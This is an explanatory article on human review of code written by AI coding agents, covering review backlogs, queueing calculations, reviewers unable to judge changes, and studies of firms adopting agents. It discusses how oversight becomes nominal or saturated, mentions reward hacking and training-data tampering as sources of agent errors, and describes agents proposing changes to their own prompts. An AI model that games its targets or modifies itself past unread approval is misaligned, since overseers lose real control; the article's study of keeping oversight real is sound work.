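# Human review of AI-produced work: backlogs, reviewers who cannot judge the work, and how to keep oversight real

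## What human review of AI work is for, and what limits it

In human review of AI work, a person inspects what an AI system has produced and accepts, corrects or rejects it before it takes effect, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written scan report. The practice is most developed in software, where programmers had checked one another's changes for decades before AI systems began writing them. Regulators also rely on it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that such rules assume reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and submit code with little step-by-step direction, have weakened that assumption because they produce changes faster than people can read them, and some of the changes are too difficult for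 their reviewers to judge.

### One change, from draft to merge

Software teams keep their code in a shared repository, and many don't let anyone change the main version directly. Instead, a programmer submits a pull request, which shows the proposed new lines against the old ones and describes what the programmer did and why. In code review, colleagues read the pull request, ask questions, request corrections and eventually approve it. The change is then merged into the main version, from which the team builds its product.

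Suppose an online shop charges tax twice on returned goods, and a developer assigns the bug to Copilot, the coding agent from the code-hosting company GitHub. The agent opens a pull request, pushes its changes to it and then requests a review, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). It works on its own cloud machine, where it can run the team's tests and linter (a program that flags style faults and common mistakes) before it pushes anything, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026). The fix that reaches the reviewer may therefore have passed every automatic check the team has.

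*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) divides code review into four stages. The reviewer works out what the change is for and which parts of the codebase it touches, inspects the changed lines, discusses them with the author, and decides whether to merge. When the author is an AI agent, the reviewer mentions the agent in comments, and it revises its work in response.

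GitHub places some human checks on work done by Copilot, its AI assistant. If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked for the work doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. By default, automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets, run only after a person allows it. But since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's AI reviewer approve pull requests, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This setting is off by default.

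*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed public activity on GitHub and found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

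The trend over time is also unclear. More than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review, and by early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written changes. Yet Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers of agent work commented less and approved more as time went on. Both findings could be true if more changes are getting a reviewer but each reviewer is doing less.

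### What review is meant to achieve

Review does more than catch mistakes, which most people would say is its purpose. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 Microsoft developers at work, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Although 44% of the programmers gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing, only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors. Another 29% of the comments suggested tidier or more readable code.

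A count of comments is a rough measure, since a flawless change attracts none. But the interviews suggested that the mismatch arose because reviewers found it hard to understand the changes, and survey respondents rated finding defects as the task that demands the most understanding. Nine in ten said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. All of this comes from one company in 2012, where review was weaker at catching serious mistakes than reviewers believed, even though the authors were people they could walk over and ask.

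Review also spreads knowledge of the system. One senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird that a review is not as good as it could have been if the reviewer learns nothing about the code. Managers wanted more than one person to know each part of the codebase, in case the expert left or was busy. This matters more when an agent writes a change, because there is no human author who already understands it. The reviewer may be the first person to understand the change, or nobody may understand it. Agarwal and colleagues call the resulting shortfall "comprehension debt", meaning that the team owns code it can no longer confidently repair or extend.

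Human review also makes someone responsible for the work. Engineers interviewed for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) said the whole team shared accountability in peer review, but it fell on the individual engineer when the reviewer was an AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that they did not reject agent-written changes as such, but wanted an accountable person behind each one who could answer questions and would look after the code once it was merged. Assigning responsibility can go wrong, however. *Flow-by-Flow* cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, without having had real control over it.

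*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can serve all these purposes more cheaply than human reviewers. It says compulsory human review of agent-written code gives only the appearance of assurance, because reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Monperrus has a point about defects, which Bacchelli and Bird's comment counts support. His case is weaker on sharing knowledge. He proposes that agents generate explanations on demand, but an explanation spreads understanding only if somebody reads it, so the problem of time remains. He also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, novel design choices, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. He therefore disagrees with defenders of review largely about how much of the work people should review.

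### Too little time, or too little understanding

Human review of AI work fails for two basic reasons. The reviewer may not have time to read the work, or may not be able to judge it.

Reviewers run short of time because agents make changes easier to produce but do not, by themselves, make them easier to check, so work shifts from the author to the reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues, whose theory of review is based on 3,100 blog posts and forum threads by practitioners, argue that reviewers read less deeply as the load rises. Sustained load also wears down their willingness to do the job well, which makes the reading shallower still. One practitioner wrote that engineers with 200 agent-written pull requests in a sprint (a work cycle, commonly of two weeks) are "skimming, not reading". This evidence is opinion and anecdote, and the theory still needs testing, but the mechanism is plausible.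 *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls the condition "oversight saturation" and connects it with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Flow-by-Flow* sets the threshold for saturation at a volume of work that persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, so one overloaded week does not qualify.

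Inability to judge is harder to see from outside, because the reviewer may have spent an hour on the change and read every line. If the tax fix touches ten files, the reviewer may want to know why the agent altered the refund module. A colleague could explain their own change, but according to Heander and colleagues, nobody can question a language model about its intent in that way, because any written trace of its reasoning may have been invented afterwards. They also say that the model presents risky and trivial lines with the same confidence. Practitioners report being less vigilant when code looks professional, which makes the problem worse. Reid and colleagues describe a further obstacle in systems of several agents, "oversight illegibility", where each agent's log may be readable but the reasoning behind a decision is scattered across many logs.

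Rahman and colleagues distinguish between whether a change is correct and whether it is reviewable. If a correct change arrives with no rationale, no evidence of testing and nobody to ask, a reviewer has no good way to find out that it is correct. Even an unfinished change can be reviewable if its author states what it is for and what remains uncertain.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. That may well be true for the best expert in the field, but the assigned reviewer is often someone else. That reviewer can be unable to judge the work even before its volume becomes a problem, as the Microsoft reviewers facing unfamiliar files found.

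A team may lack the time to review work or the understanding to judge it, and the two shortages need different remedies. More reviewers or more hours will relieve a lack of time but do little for a team in which nobody understands the refund module. Each shortage also worsens the other. People learn a system partly by reviewing it carefully, so a team that skims for a year will be less able to judge the next year's changes, even if it has cleared its queue.

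### Oversight demand, capacity and gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of a process as the extent to which people understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the results they want. The definition was written for AI research and development, but it fits the tax fix just as well. Reviewers lack informed control when they approve code they cannot follow, or when they see a flaw but have no power to block the merge.

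Three quantities follow. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs, given its volume, its error rate and its stakes. Oversight capacity is how much the organisation could exercise, given its people's time and understanding and its tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved:

*oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved*

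The second term is the oversight achieved, and that can fall well short of capacity, because organisations skip oversight they could afford, through negligence or to save money. Say a team's agents produce changes in a week that would take 60 hours to review properly. The reviewers have 40 hours available and spend 25. The gap is 35 hours, of which 20 come from a lack of capacity and 15 from capacity that nobody used. Hiring would address the 20. The other 15 are a matter of management. (Hours are a convenience here. They leave out understanding, and Chan and colleagues propose a range of measures instead of a single unit. They also track changes in demand and leave its absolute level open, since people disagree about how much delay and expense oversight is worth.)

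Automation can widen the gap between the review that is needed and the review people can do. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per week, and they may make more errors than people do, because of limited ability, tampering with their training data, or reward hacking, in which a system meets its target as literally specified but not as intended. If AI progress speeds up, each decision to build the next model may also carry higher stakes. Meanwhile, the capacity for review can shrink. A company that needs fewer researchers to do the work has fewer people to check it, and those who remain lose the detailed knowledge that comes from writing code themselves. The results may also be harder to follow, for instance when they rest on unfamiliar mathematics.

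Automation can also narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for oversight. Agents leave far more detailed logs than human colleagues do. An organisation can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical with people, who would not tolerate it. AI tools may do part of the checking, and better models may make fewer mistakes.

Chan and colleagues present all of these as possibilities, and they proposed their measures because there is so little data on which of them prevail. Some of the benefits also depend on choices that organisations may not make. The clearest example is the time researchers save. Chan and colleagues note that researchers might spend it building more capable systems, which would raise demand without adding capacity.

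### What a reviewer needs

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes "fictional human oversight", in which an organisation keeps the appearance of human control but the reviewer has no practical ability to exercise independent judgement. The paper lists time, expertise, evidence, authority and incentives as things such a reviewer may lack. A plainer term is nominal oversight, where a person formally approves AI work but lacks the means to change the outcome.

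To review the tax fix, a person needs enough time to read ten files and think about them, and enough expertise to know how the shop calculates refunds. They also need evidence, which means the original complaint, the full change and the test results, not just the agent's own summary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the need for evidence into three conditions: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If a failing test appears on page nine of a log, the information is available, but the reviewer may not notice it.

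A reviewer has authority if they can refuse and the refusal holds. Reid and colleagues warn of arrangements in which people can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene, and they recommend giving reviewers the power to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools or roll back what it has done. Gaube and colleagues add that the intervention must be feasible at that moment. For example, the right to halt a release is of little use if halting it would take a shop's website down on its busiest day.

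Incentives are the easiest condition to overlook because an organisation chart doesn't show them. A reviewer may have enough time, knowledge and evidence, and the power to refuse the work, but still be under a productivity target that rewards quick acceptance.

The list comes from a synthesis of earlier research, and Kasneci and Kasneci did not test which condition matters most. It is still a useful checklist, because the absence of any one condition can be enough to make a review nominal. It also explains why a record of approvals is weak evidence of real review. If reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, as Kasneci and Kasneci observe, the AI system may be very good or the review may be nominal, and the record does not show which.

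### Three settings

The same problem arises in three settings, with different consequences when review fails. The most common is an ordinary software team, like the one that runs the online shop. A bad merge there can be expensive, particularly if it exposes customers' data, but the team can usually revert it once somebody notices.

AI developers face a harder version of this problem because their models help build the next models. AI R&D automation is the use of AI for parts of that work, including proposing research ideas, writing and running experiments, and analysing the results. AI already writes most new code at the leading companies, but reviewers there must also judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion. A single piece of research may consist of hundreds of commits (saved sets of edits) spread over many pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel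 Selsam, who wrote that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because a flaw in a trained model may require the company to train it again, and the flaw may never be detected.

The third setting is an agent that proposes changes to its own prompt (the standing instructions it works under), tools or code. An agent that keeps misreading dates might propose one new sentence for its prompt. The reviewer can read the sentence in seconds, but it will affect every task the agent does afterwards, including the next change it proposes. If this loop repeated often enough, with real gains each time, it would be a small case of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of scientists, declared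 in 2024 that AI systems must not be able to replicate or upgrade themselves unless people expressly approve the step and help carry it out. Bodkin and colleagues argue that an organisation can meet that condition only if the people approving the step understand what they are approving.

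## Working out whether reviewers can keep up

A team can find out whether it has enough time for review by comparing the amount of work that arrives with the amount its reviewers can handle. This comparison needs few inputs, but it measures only time, and a team with enough time can still approve code that nobody understands.

### The inputs

Suppose the online shop's agents and developers submit 80 pull requests a week, a count taken from the repository. The reviewers have to supply the number of hours available for review, based on the time they actually spend on it. Here six reviewers each reserve 8 hours a week, for a total of 48. That is realistic, since Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found a median of 6 to 10 hours a week in a survey at Microsoft. An older study cited in *ReviewRanker* (2023) put the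 average there at four.

The time each change takes is harder to measure, because many changes go through more than one round. If a round takes 20 minutes and a third of all rounds end in a request for another, the average change needs 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 rounds, or 30 minutes. The team should time careful reviews. If reviewers are already skimming, their average time will be too low, and the calculation will overstate how many changes they can review properly.

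At 30 minutes per change, 48 hours is enough for 96 changes a week. Utilisation is the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which reviewers can handle it, so here it is 80 ÷ 96, or 83%. Each reviewer handles about 13 changes a week. That is more than three times the median at Google in 2018, which was four reviews per developer per week according to *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025).

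The slack is also easily used up. If one of the six reviewers goes on holiday, capacity falls to 80 changes a week and utilisation reaches 100%. Utilisation also reaches 100% if the average change starts to need 1.8 rounds of review instead of 1.5.

### How long a change waits

Even at 83% utilisation there is a queue, because changes arrive in clusters and some take much longer to review than others. The simplest formula for a single queue is:

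*mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)*

An item's time in the system runs from its submission to the end of its review. When reviewers can handle 96 items a week and 80 arrive, this time averages 1/16 of a week, or 2.5 hours of a 40-hour working week.

| Arrivals per week | Utilisation | Mean time in the system (working hours) | Changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 83% | 2.5 | 5 |
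| 90 | 94% | 6.7 | 15 |
| 95 | 99% | 40 | 95 |

A 19% increase in arrivals, from 80 to 95, makes the average time sixteen times as long. A team that judges its workload by how busy people are will hardly notice the difference between 94% and 99% busy.

The last column comes from Little's law, under which the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. If 80 changes arrive a week and each spends an average of 1/16 of a week in the system, there are five in the system on average. The law holds for almost any stable queue, whatever the pattern of arrivals, so a team can also use it to calculate the average time from the number of open changes. If the shop has 40 open pull requests on a typical day and 80 arrive each week, the average one stays open for half a week, or 20 working hours. The formula predicted 2.5 hours, so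 either the inputs are wrong or changes are waiting for something other than a reviewer, such as an author's corrections.

The waiting-time formula needs stronger assumptions than Little's law. It assumes that changes arrive at random around a steady average and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes a single reviewer, so the calculation treats the shop's six part-time reviewers as one person who finishes a change every 25 minutes. If all six review only on Tuesdays, a change submitted on Wednesday will wait most of a week, whatever the formula gives.

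Treating the team as one queue can also hide a shortage. If only two of the six reviewers understand the refund module, they can together handle 32 changes a week. The module's backlog will then grow by three a week if 35 of the 80 weekly changes touch it, even though the team as a whole appears to have time to spare. For this reason, Bartolucci and Vivo's mathematical model of people reviewing AI output (*Queue & AI*, 2026) measures capacity by the attention of the scarcest reviewers instead of by headcount.

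Their model also drops the assumption about review times. The average wait before a review begins is then the product of three factors:

*wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × mean review time*

Here ρ is utilisation, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Exponentially distributed review times have a c² of 1, so the wait plus the review itself takes 2.5 hours, as before. If a few enormous changes raise c² to 3 while the average review time stays the same, the total rises to 4.6 hours.

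Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI work tends to have this uneven pattern because some errors pass review and need repair later. In their illustration, which uses invented numbers, a person needs an hour to do a task by hand. An AI draft takes half an hour to review, but 15% of drafts come back for repairs that take, on average, a further two hours and twenty minutes. The AI route is still faster on average, at 51 minutes against 60. But when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, they wait longer than they would if people did everything by hand. The example shows why a team should count repairs as part of the time per change. If the shop's reviewers had to make the same repairs, each change would take them 51 minutes instead of 30, and they could handle only 56 a week.

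### When arrivals exceed capacity

At 100% utilisation or more, the formula no longer applies because the queue never settles. Suppose the shop adopts coding agents more widely and arrivals rise by 35.7%. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) estimated this increase for firms adopting agents. The shop would then receive 108.6 changes a week but could review only 96, so its backlog would grow by about 12.6 a week, or about 655 in a year. If arrivals then fell back to 80 a week, the reviewers could reduce the backlog by 16 changes a week and would need 41 weeks to clear it.

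The same study found that active review took 58.5% longer. That figure measures elapsed time, so reviewers' own minutes may not have risen in proportion. If they did, each change would take about 48 minutes, capacity would fall to about 61 changes a week, and the backlog would grow by about 48 a week. Even with arrivals still at 80, slower review alone would add about 19 changes a week to the backlog, more than the extra arrivals alone would add.

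Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated a software team with eight developers and two reviewers. When AI wrote every change, the reviewers had almost no spare time (utilisation of about one), and the average wait for review showed a similarly abrupt rise, from 2.8 hours to 72. In the simulation, AI-written code shortened delivery times only where reviewers had capacity to spare.

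Reviews may be slower partly because changes are getting bigger, but measurements of the increase vary widely. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the analytics company Faros AI that pull requests were 154% larger, and review time 91% longer, in teams with high AI adoption. *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation* (Arcolano, 2025) reports an increase in size of only 18%. Arcolano used data from Jellyfish, a rival company where he is head of research.

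The difference matters to the shop. Alenezi assumes that review time grows with the number of changed lines raised to the power 0.7, so doubling a change makes it take about 1.6 times as long to review. On that assumption, an 18% increase in size leaves the shop able to review 85 changes a week, and each of the 80 that arrive would still get through in about seven hours. An increase of 154% cuts capacity to 50, and the backlog grows by 30 a week. On the same assumption, Faros AI's 154% increase would make reviews take 92% longer, close to the 91% the company measured, though one match is weak evidence for the assumption. A team should measure the size of its own changes before relying on either vendor's number.

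### What happens instead of an endless queue

Long before a year's backlog reaches 2,500 unread pull requests, reviewers on most teams start to read faster, leave some changes unread, or approve changes they haven't read. The backlog then stops growing, so the dashboard looks healthy again even though the changes are getting less scrutiny.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can happen without anybody being lazy. Their reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and decides whether a proper check is worth the time. Checking is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds a threshold:

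*threshold = θ ÷ (κ × K)*

In this formula, θ is the value of an hour of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking removes the risk of error, and K is the loss if an error gets through. A busy queue raises θ, because every hour spent on one draft delays all the others. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common, the extra checking lengthens the queue, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would previously have checked a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, but now lets it through unread. Reviewers in the model are more selective than most people are, but the model explains how scrutiny can fall just as the work becomes riskier.

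A short formula gives the cost:

*escaped defects = N × d × (1 − r × c)*

N is the number of changes, d the average number of serious defects per change, r the share of changes that somebody reads, and c the catch rate, or the share of real defects that reviewers find in the changes they read. If 100 changes contain 10 serious defects (d = 0.1), and reviewers read half of the changes (r = 0.5) and find 60% of the defects in them (c = 0.6), review stops 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the defects. The other seven escape, although the repository records all 100 changes as approved.

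Before the shop's workload rose, its reviewers read all 80 changes. With the same values of d and c, 3.2 serious defects a week got past them. Now that 108.6 changes arrive and each needs 48 minutes, they can read only 56% carefully, and 7.2 defects escape. Escaped defects have more than doubled, while the number of changes has gone up by about a third.

The formula assumes that defects are equally common in read and unread changes. Reviewers can stop more defects than it predicts if they read the changes most likely to contain them. If the half they read contains 80% of the defects, review stops 48% of all defects instead of 30%.

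### Reading faster

Whether reading everything faster is better than leaving half of it unread depends on how quickly the catch rate falls as reviewers speed up. Most of the measurements of this are decades old and come from code inspection, a more formal predecessor of today's code review.

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects several studies of inspection speed and error detection. In a 1993 study by Basili and Perricone, inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines at 50 lines an hour, 1.2% at 150 and 0.6% at 200. In Russell's 1991 study, the rate fell from 3.7% at 150 lines an hour to 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. Slower inspectors found more errors per line in both studies, but the studies differ on how fast is too fast. Russell's inspectors did well at 150 lines an hour, close to the speed at which the other group's detection rate halved.

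*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that peer reviewers in one organisation found 68% of defects while reviewing a little over 200 lines an hour. At that speed, the shop's 30 minutes would be enough to read 100 lines once.

The best-known limits for code review come from a 2006 study at Cisco, in which 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases, according to a passage from the full study quoted on Conley's blog. The company that ran the study sold the review software Cisco was using. Reviewers also chose their own speeds, so some may have slowed down because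 the code was bad.

Some recent pull requests far exceed these limits. An engineer at threedots.tech described a seemingly simple feature that took 50,000 lines of largely AI-generated code. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take 250 hours, more than five weeks of the shop's entire review time. The same post shows a pull request that added almost 1.3 million lines and received a single comment, "lgtm" (looks good to me). The shop's six reviewers would need about two and a half years to read it.

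The old figures also show that slow reading doesn't always find the most errors per hour. Russell's inspectors found about 5.6 errors an hour when they read 150 lines an hour, and 6 when they read 750. At the faster rate they found far fewer errors per line, but they covered five times as many lines. If the shop's reviewers behaved the same way, skimming every change would stop about as many defects as reading half of them carefully. Careful reading would still have an advantage, because the team could choose the riskiest changes and would know which ones nobody had read, whereas skimmed changes all look equally safe.

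Figures from 1991 are too old to rely on heavily, and newer research has measured how reviewers behave more often than what they catch. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes this to wider changes in software development. A team that bases its calculation on last year's minutes per change may therefore be using a figure that already reflects less careful review.

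### What each remedy would take

The overloaded shop receives 108.6 changes a week, and each needs about 48 minutes of review. That adds up to 86 hours of work, but the shop has only 48 hours available for review each week. The table shows how far the shop would have to take each remedy if it used no other.

| Remedy | To stop the backlog growing | To get back to about 83% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
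| More reviewers | 11 instead of 6 | 13 |
| Fewer arrivals | 60 a week | 50 a week |
| Smaller changes, no more of them | 43% of their present length | a third of their present length |
| Less reading per change | 26 minutes | 22 minutes |

The figures in the middle column are bare minimums. With 11 reviewers the queue would be stable, but a change would spend an average of 16 working hours in it.

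More reviewers would let the shop read everything without lowering its catch rate. But people review unfamiliar code more slowly, so seven newcomers would add less capacity than the table shows, at least for the first few months.

Sending fewer changes to review would reduce both the number of defects and the amount of reading, but the shop would give up more than half of the changes it now produces. *Pomona* (2026) describes how a team at Bloomberg limited the volume from Pomona, a tool that proposes small improvements to code, by having a team member start it by hand for each new pull request. The tool produced 39 pull requests in three months, or about three a week, and the team accepted 32. The example shows that a limit can work, but it is weak evidence about a team facing a hundred a week.

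Smaller changes help most if the agents write less code overall. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, recommends "stacked" pull requests, which break a feature into a series of small changes that build on one another. Under Alenezi's assumption about size, cutting every change in half without reducing the total amount of code would raise the shop's reading from 86 hours a week to 106, because two small reviews take longer than one large one. He also assumes that a reviewer's chance of spotting a defect falls with the square root of a change's size once it exceeds 100 lines, so splitting a 400-line change into four would double the catch rate for about 50% more reading. The exponents for reading time and detection are both assumptions, but older evidence on detection points the same way. Barnard and Price reported in 1994 that inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller, though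 *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* notes that no experiment had varied module size systematically.

Spending less time reading each change is the remedy that takes the least effort and is easiest to adopt by accident. It is reasonable when something else has taken over part of the work, such as a linter that has already checked style. Otherwise, the shop is accepting a lower catch rate. In the Cisco study, reviewers found very few defects in changes that authors had annotated before review. A check of 300 such reviews suggested that the authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code, rather than that the notes had made reviewers less careful. An agent's notes may not have the same effect, because an agent can produce a fluent explanation without finding anything wrong.

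None of these is realistic alone, but the shop could combine moderate versions of several. With eight reviewers, a limit of 90 changes a week and changes about a third shorter, each review would take about 35 minutes. Utilisation would be 82%, and the average change would get through review in about two hours. The shop should then check the next stage too. Scott Logic warns that faster approval can just move the queue to testing or deployment.

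## What happens when more work arrives than people can read

Some organisations that receive more work than their reviewers can read have moved people from coding to review and accepted longer waits. In others, reviewers read less thoroughly, or teams merge changes that nobody has reviewed. The evidence conflicts on which response is usual. The largest study of companies found that reviews became slower and reported bugs did not rise. But many reviewers in a large survey described rushed reading and fatigue, and reviews in public repositories have become faster.

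### Firms before and after they adopted agents

The online shop's 35.7% increase in pull requests came from an estimate by Chen and Stratton, Harvard economists who studied companies that use Jellyfish's software to track their engineers. Jellyfish's records combine GitHub activity with calendars, staff lists and Jira, where teams list pieces of work as "issues" and mark each one resolved once the code is live. This let Chen and Stratton follow work from the first lines of code to the finished feature. According to Woodruff's summary, which is the source of the November figures below, the 14 November 2026 version of their paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

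Firms that adopt agents may differ from firms that don't, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting at different times. For example, if pull requests rose by 45% over a year at firms that adopted agents in the spring and by 10% at firms that had not yet adopted them, the researchers would assume the 10% rise would have happened anyway and attribute the other 35 percentage points to the agents.

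This works only if the early adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. Chen and Stratton find that plausible because the time firms spend on security checks, legal approval and small trials varies widely, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast they are growing. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they started work on a big new product, since their pull requests would have risen anyway.

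| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Much of the extra code did not become extra finished work. The 13.7% rise in resolved issues is of borderline statistical significance, and it implies that each finished issue took about 19% more pull requests than before. Some of the gain could be hidden if issues had become bigger, but in an earlier version of the paper, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

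The firms moved effort from writing code to reviewing it. On these estimates, an engineer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 8 reviewing would now spend about 15.5 hours coding and 11.5 reviewing. Knowledge of the code limits how much effort a firm can move to review, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

A few days before he wrote about the paper, Woodruff argued that most overloaded teams end up rubber-stamping the work they review. After reading the paper, he withdrew that claim and concluded that the typical firm "responds by reading harder".

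### Whether slower review was more careful

The figures don't quite support Woodruff's new conclusion either. If the estimates for review labour and lines of code both describe firms' totals, then labour rose by 43.4% while the code to be read rose by 44%. Reviewers would have spent about as much effort on each line as they did before. That is a much better result than rubber-stamping, but it isn't reading harder. (The labour figures are estimates too, so the near-perfect match may be partly luck.)

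The rise in comments also doesn't necessarily mean that people commented more. By the time of the study, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, although people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. If the count includes AI comments, the tools could have written all the additional ones. For example, if a team's comments rose from 100 to 139, AI could have written the extra 39 while people wrote 100, which is still most of the comments but no more than before.

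Elapsed time can also mislead. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of coding agents at a fintech startup, points out that the time from opening a pull request to its first approval includes implementation time, because a pull request can be opened before it is ready for review. Agents that open a pull request before doing the work, as GitHub's Copilot does, would lengthen the measured time to approval even if reviewers responded as quickly as ever. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since active review took longer too.

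The study's best news is that each developer's bug reports stayed level while pull requests rose by more than a third, so bug reports per pull request fell by about a quarter. But Jira tickets are a poor measure of how severe a failure is. As Woodruff notes, the paper contains no data on outages. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-generated code had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. If he's right, the average company may handle the load worse than the companies in the study.

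Chen and Stratton revised the study as their data grew, so other figures for it are still in circulation. Jellyfish described a preliminary version, covering 500 companies, that found no significant increase in features shipped. A version from August 2026 covered 718 firms, with data up to March. It found a 23% increase in pull requests but no statistically significant increase in resolved issues, and it ruled out an increase in resolved issues of more than 12%. The November estimate of 13.7% is just above that limit. Agents improved a great deal between March and August, so firms may have started to finish more work with them, but the set of firms also changed.

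Jellyfish supplied the data, but under the research agreement it checked the manuscript only for proprietary information. In its own account of the preliminary version, Jellyfish says that pull requests are "moving through pipelines faster", whereas Chen and Stratton found the opposite for agents. Jellyfish described trends across its customers, while Chen and Stratton estimated the effect of adoption by comparing firms that adopted agents with firms that had not. Waits could therefore have shortened everywhere for other reasons, even if agents made them longer than they would otherwise have been.

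Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff expects companies to respond to this gap by putting pressure on reviewers. Companies could make changes smaller and easier to understand, or let more changes through automatically and set targets for merging quickly.

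### From written code to released software

The gap between code and finished software is much wider in public projects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched confidential Microsoft data on AI tool use with the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. According to Quartz (2026), the amount of code rose by 741%, while releases (published versions of a program) rose by 20%. Each new generation of tools widened the gap.

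The 741% increase and Chen and Stratton's 44% come from studies that measured different groups. Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers who used the tools. Chen and Stratton counted a whole firm as treated once it had adopted the tools, including engineers who hardly used them, and they say this is probably why their estimates are lower than others.

The public data leave out companies' internal software and measure quality only indirectly, through app-store ratings and downloads. Part of the gap could also be a delay. Quartz notes that code written today may ship months later and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025.

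Review may not be the only cause of the gap. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that AI helps most at the start of development, before the steps that people lead, which include much besides review. The consultancy Bain estimates that writing and testing code takes up 25% to 35% of development, as Dubach notes on his blog. At 30%, doubling the speed of that work would save only 15% of the total time, even if review took no longer than before. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may also spend the time they save on extra testing or old faults, and that cautious companies may assign agents to minor maintenance, which does little for customers.

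After agents arrived, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton treat these changes as evidence that review matters. A bottleneck in requirements or design would have held back finished work without changing reviews in this way.

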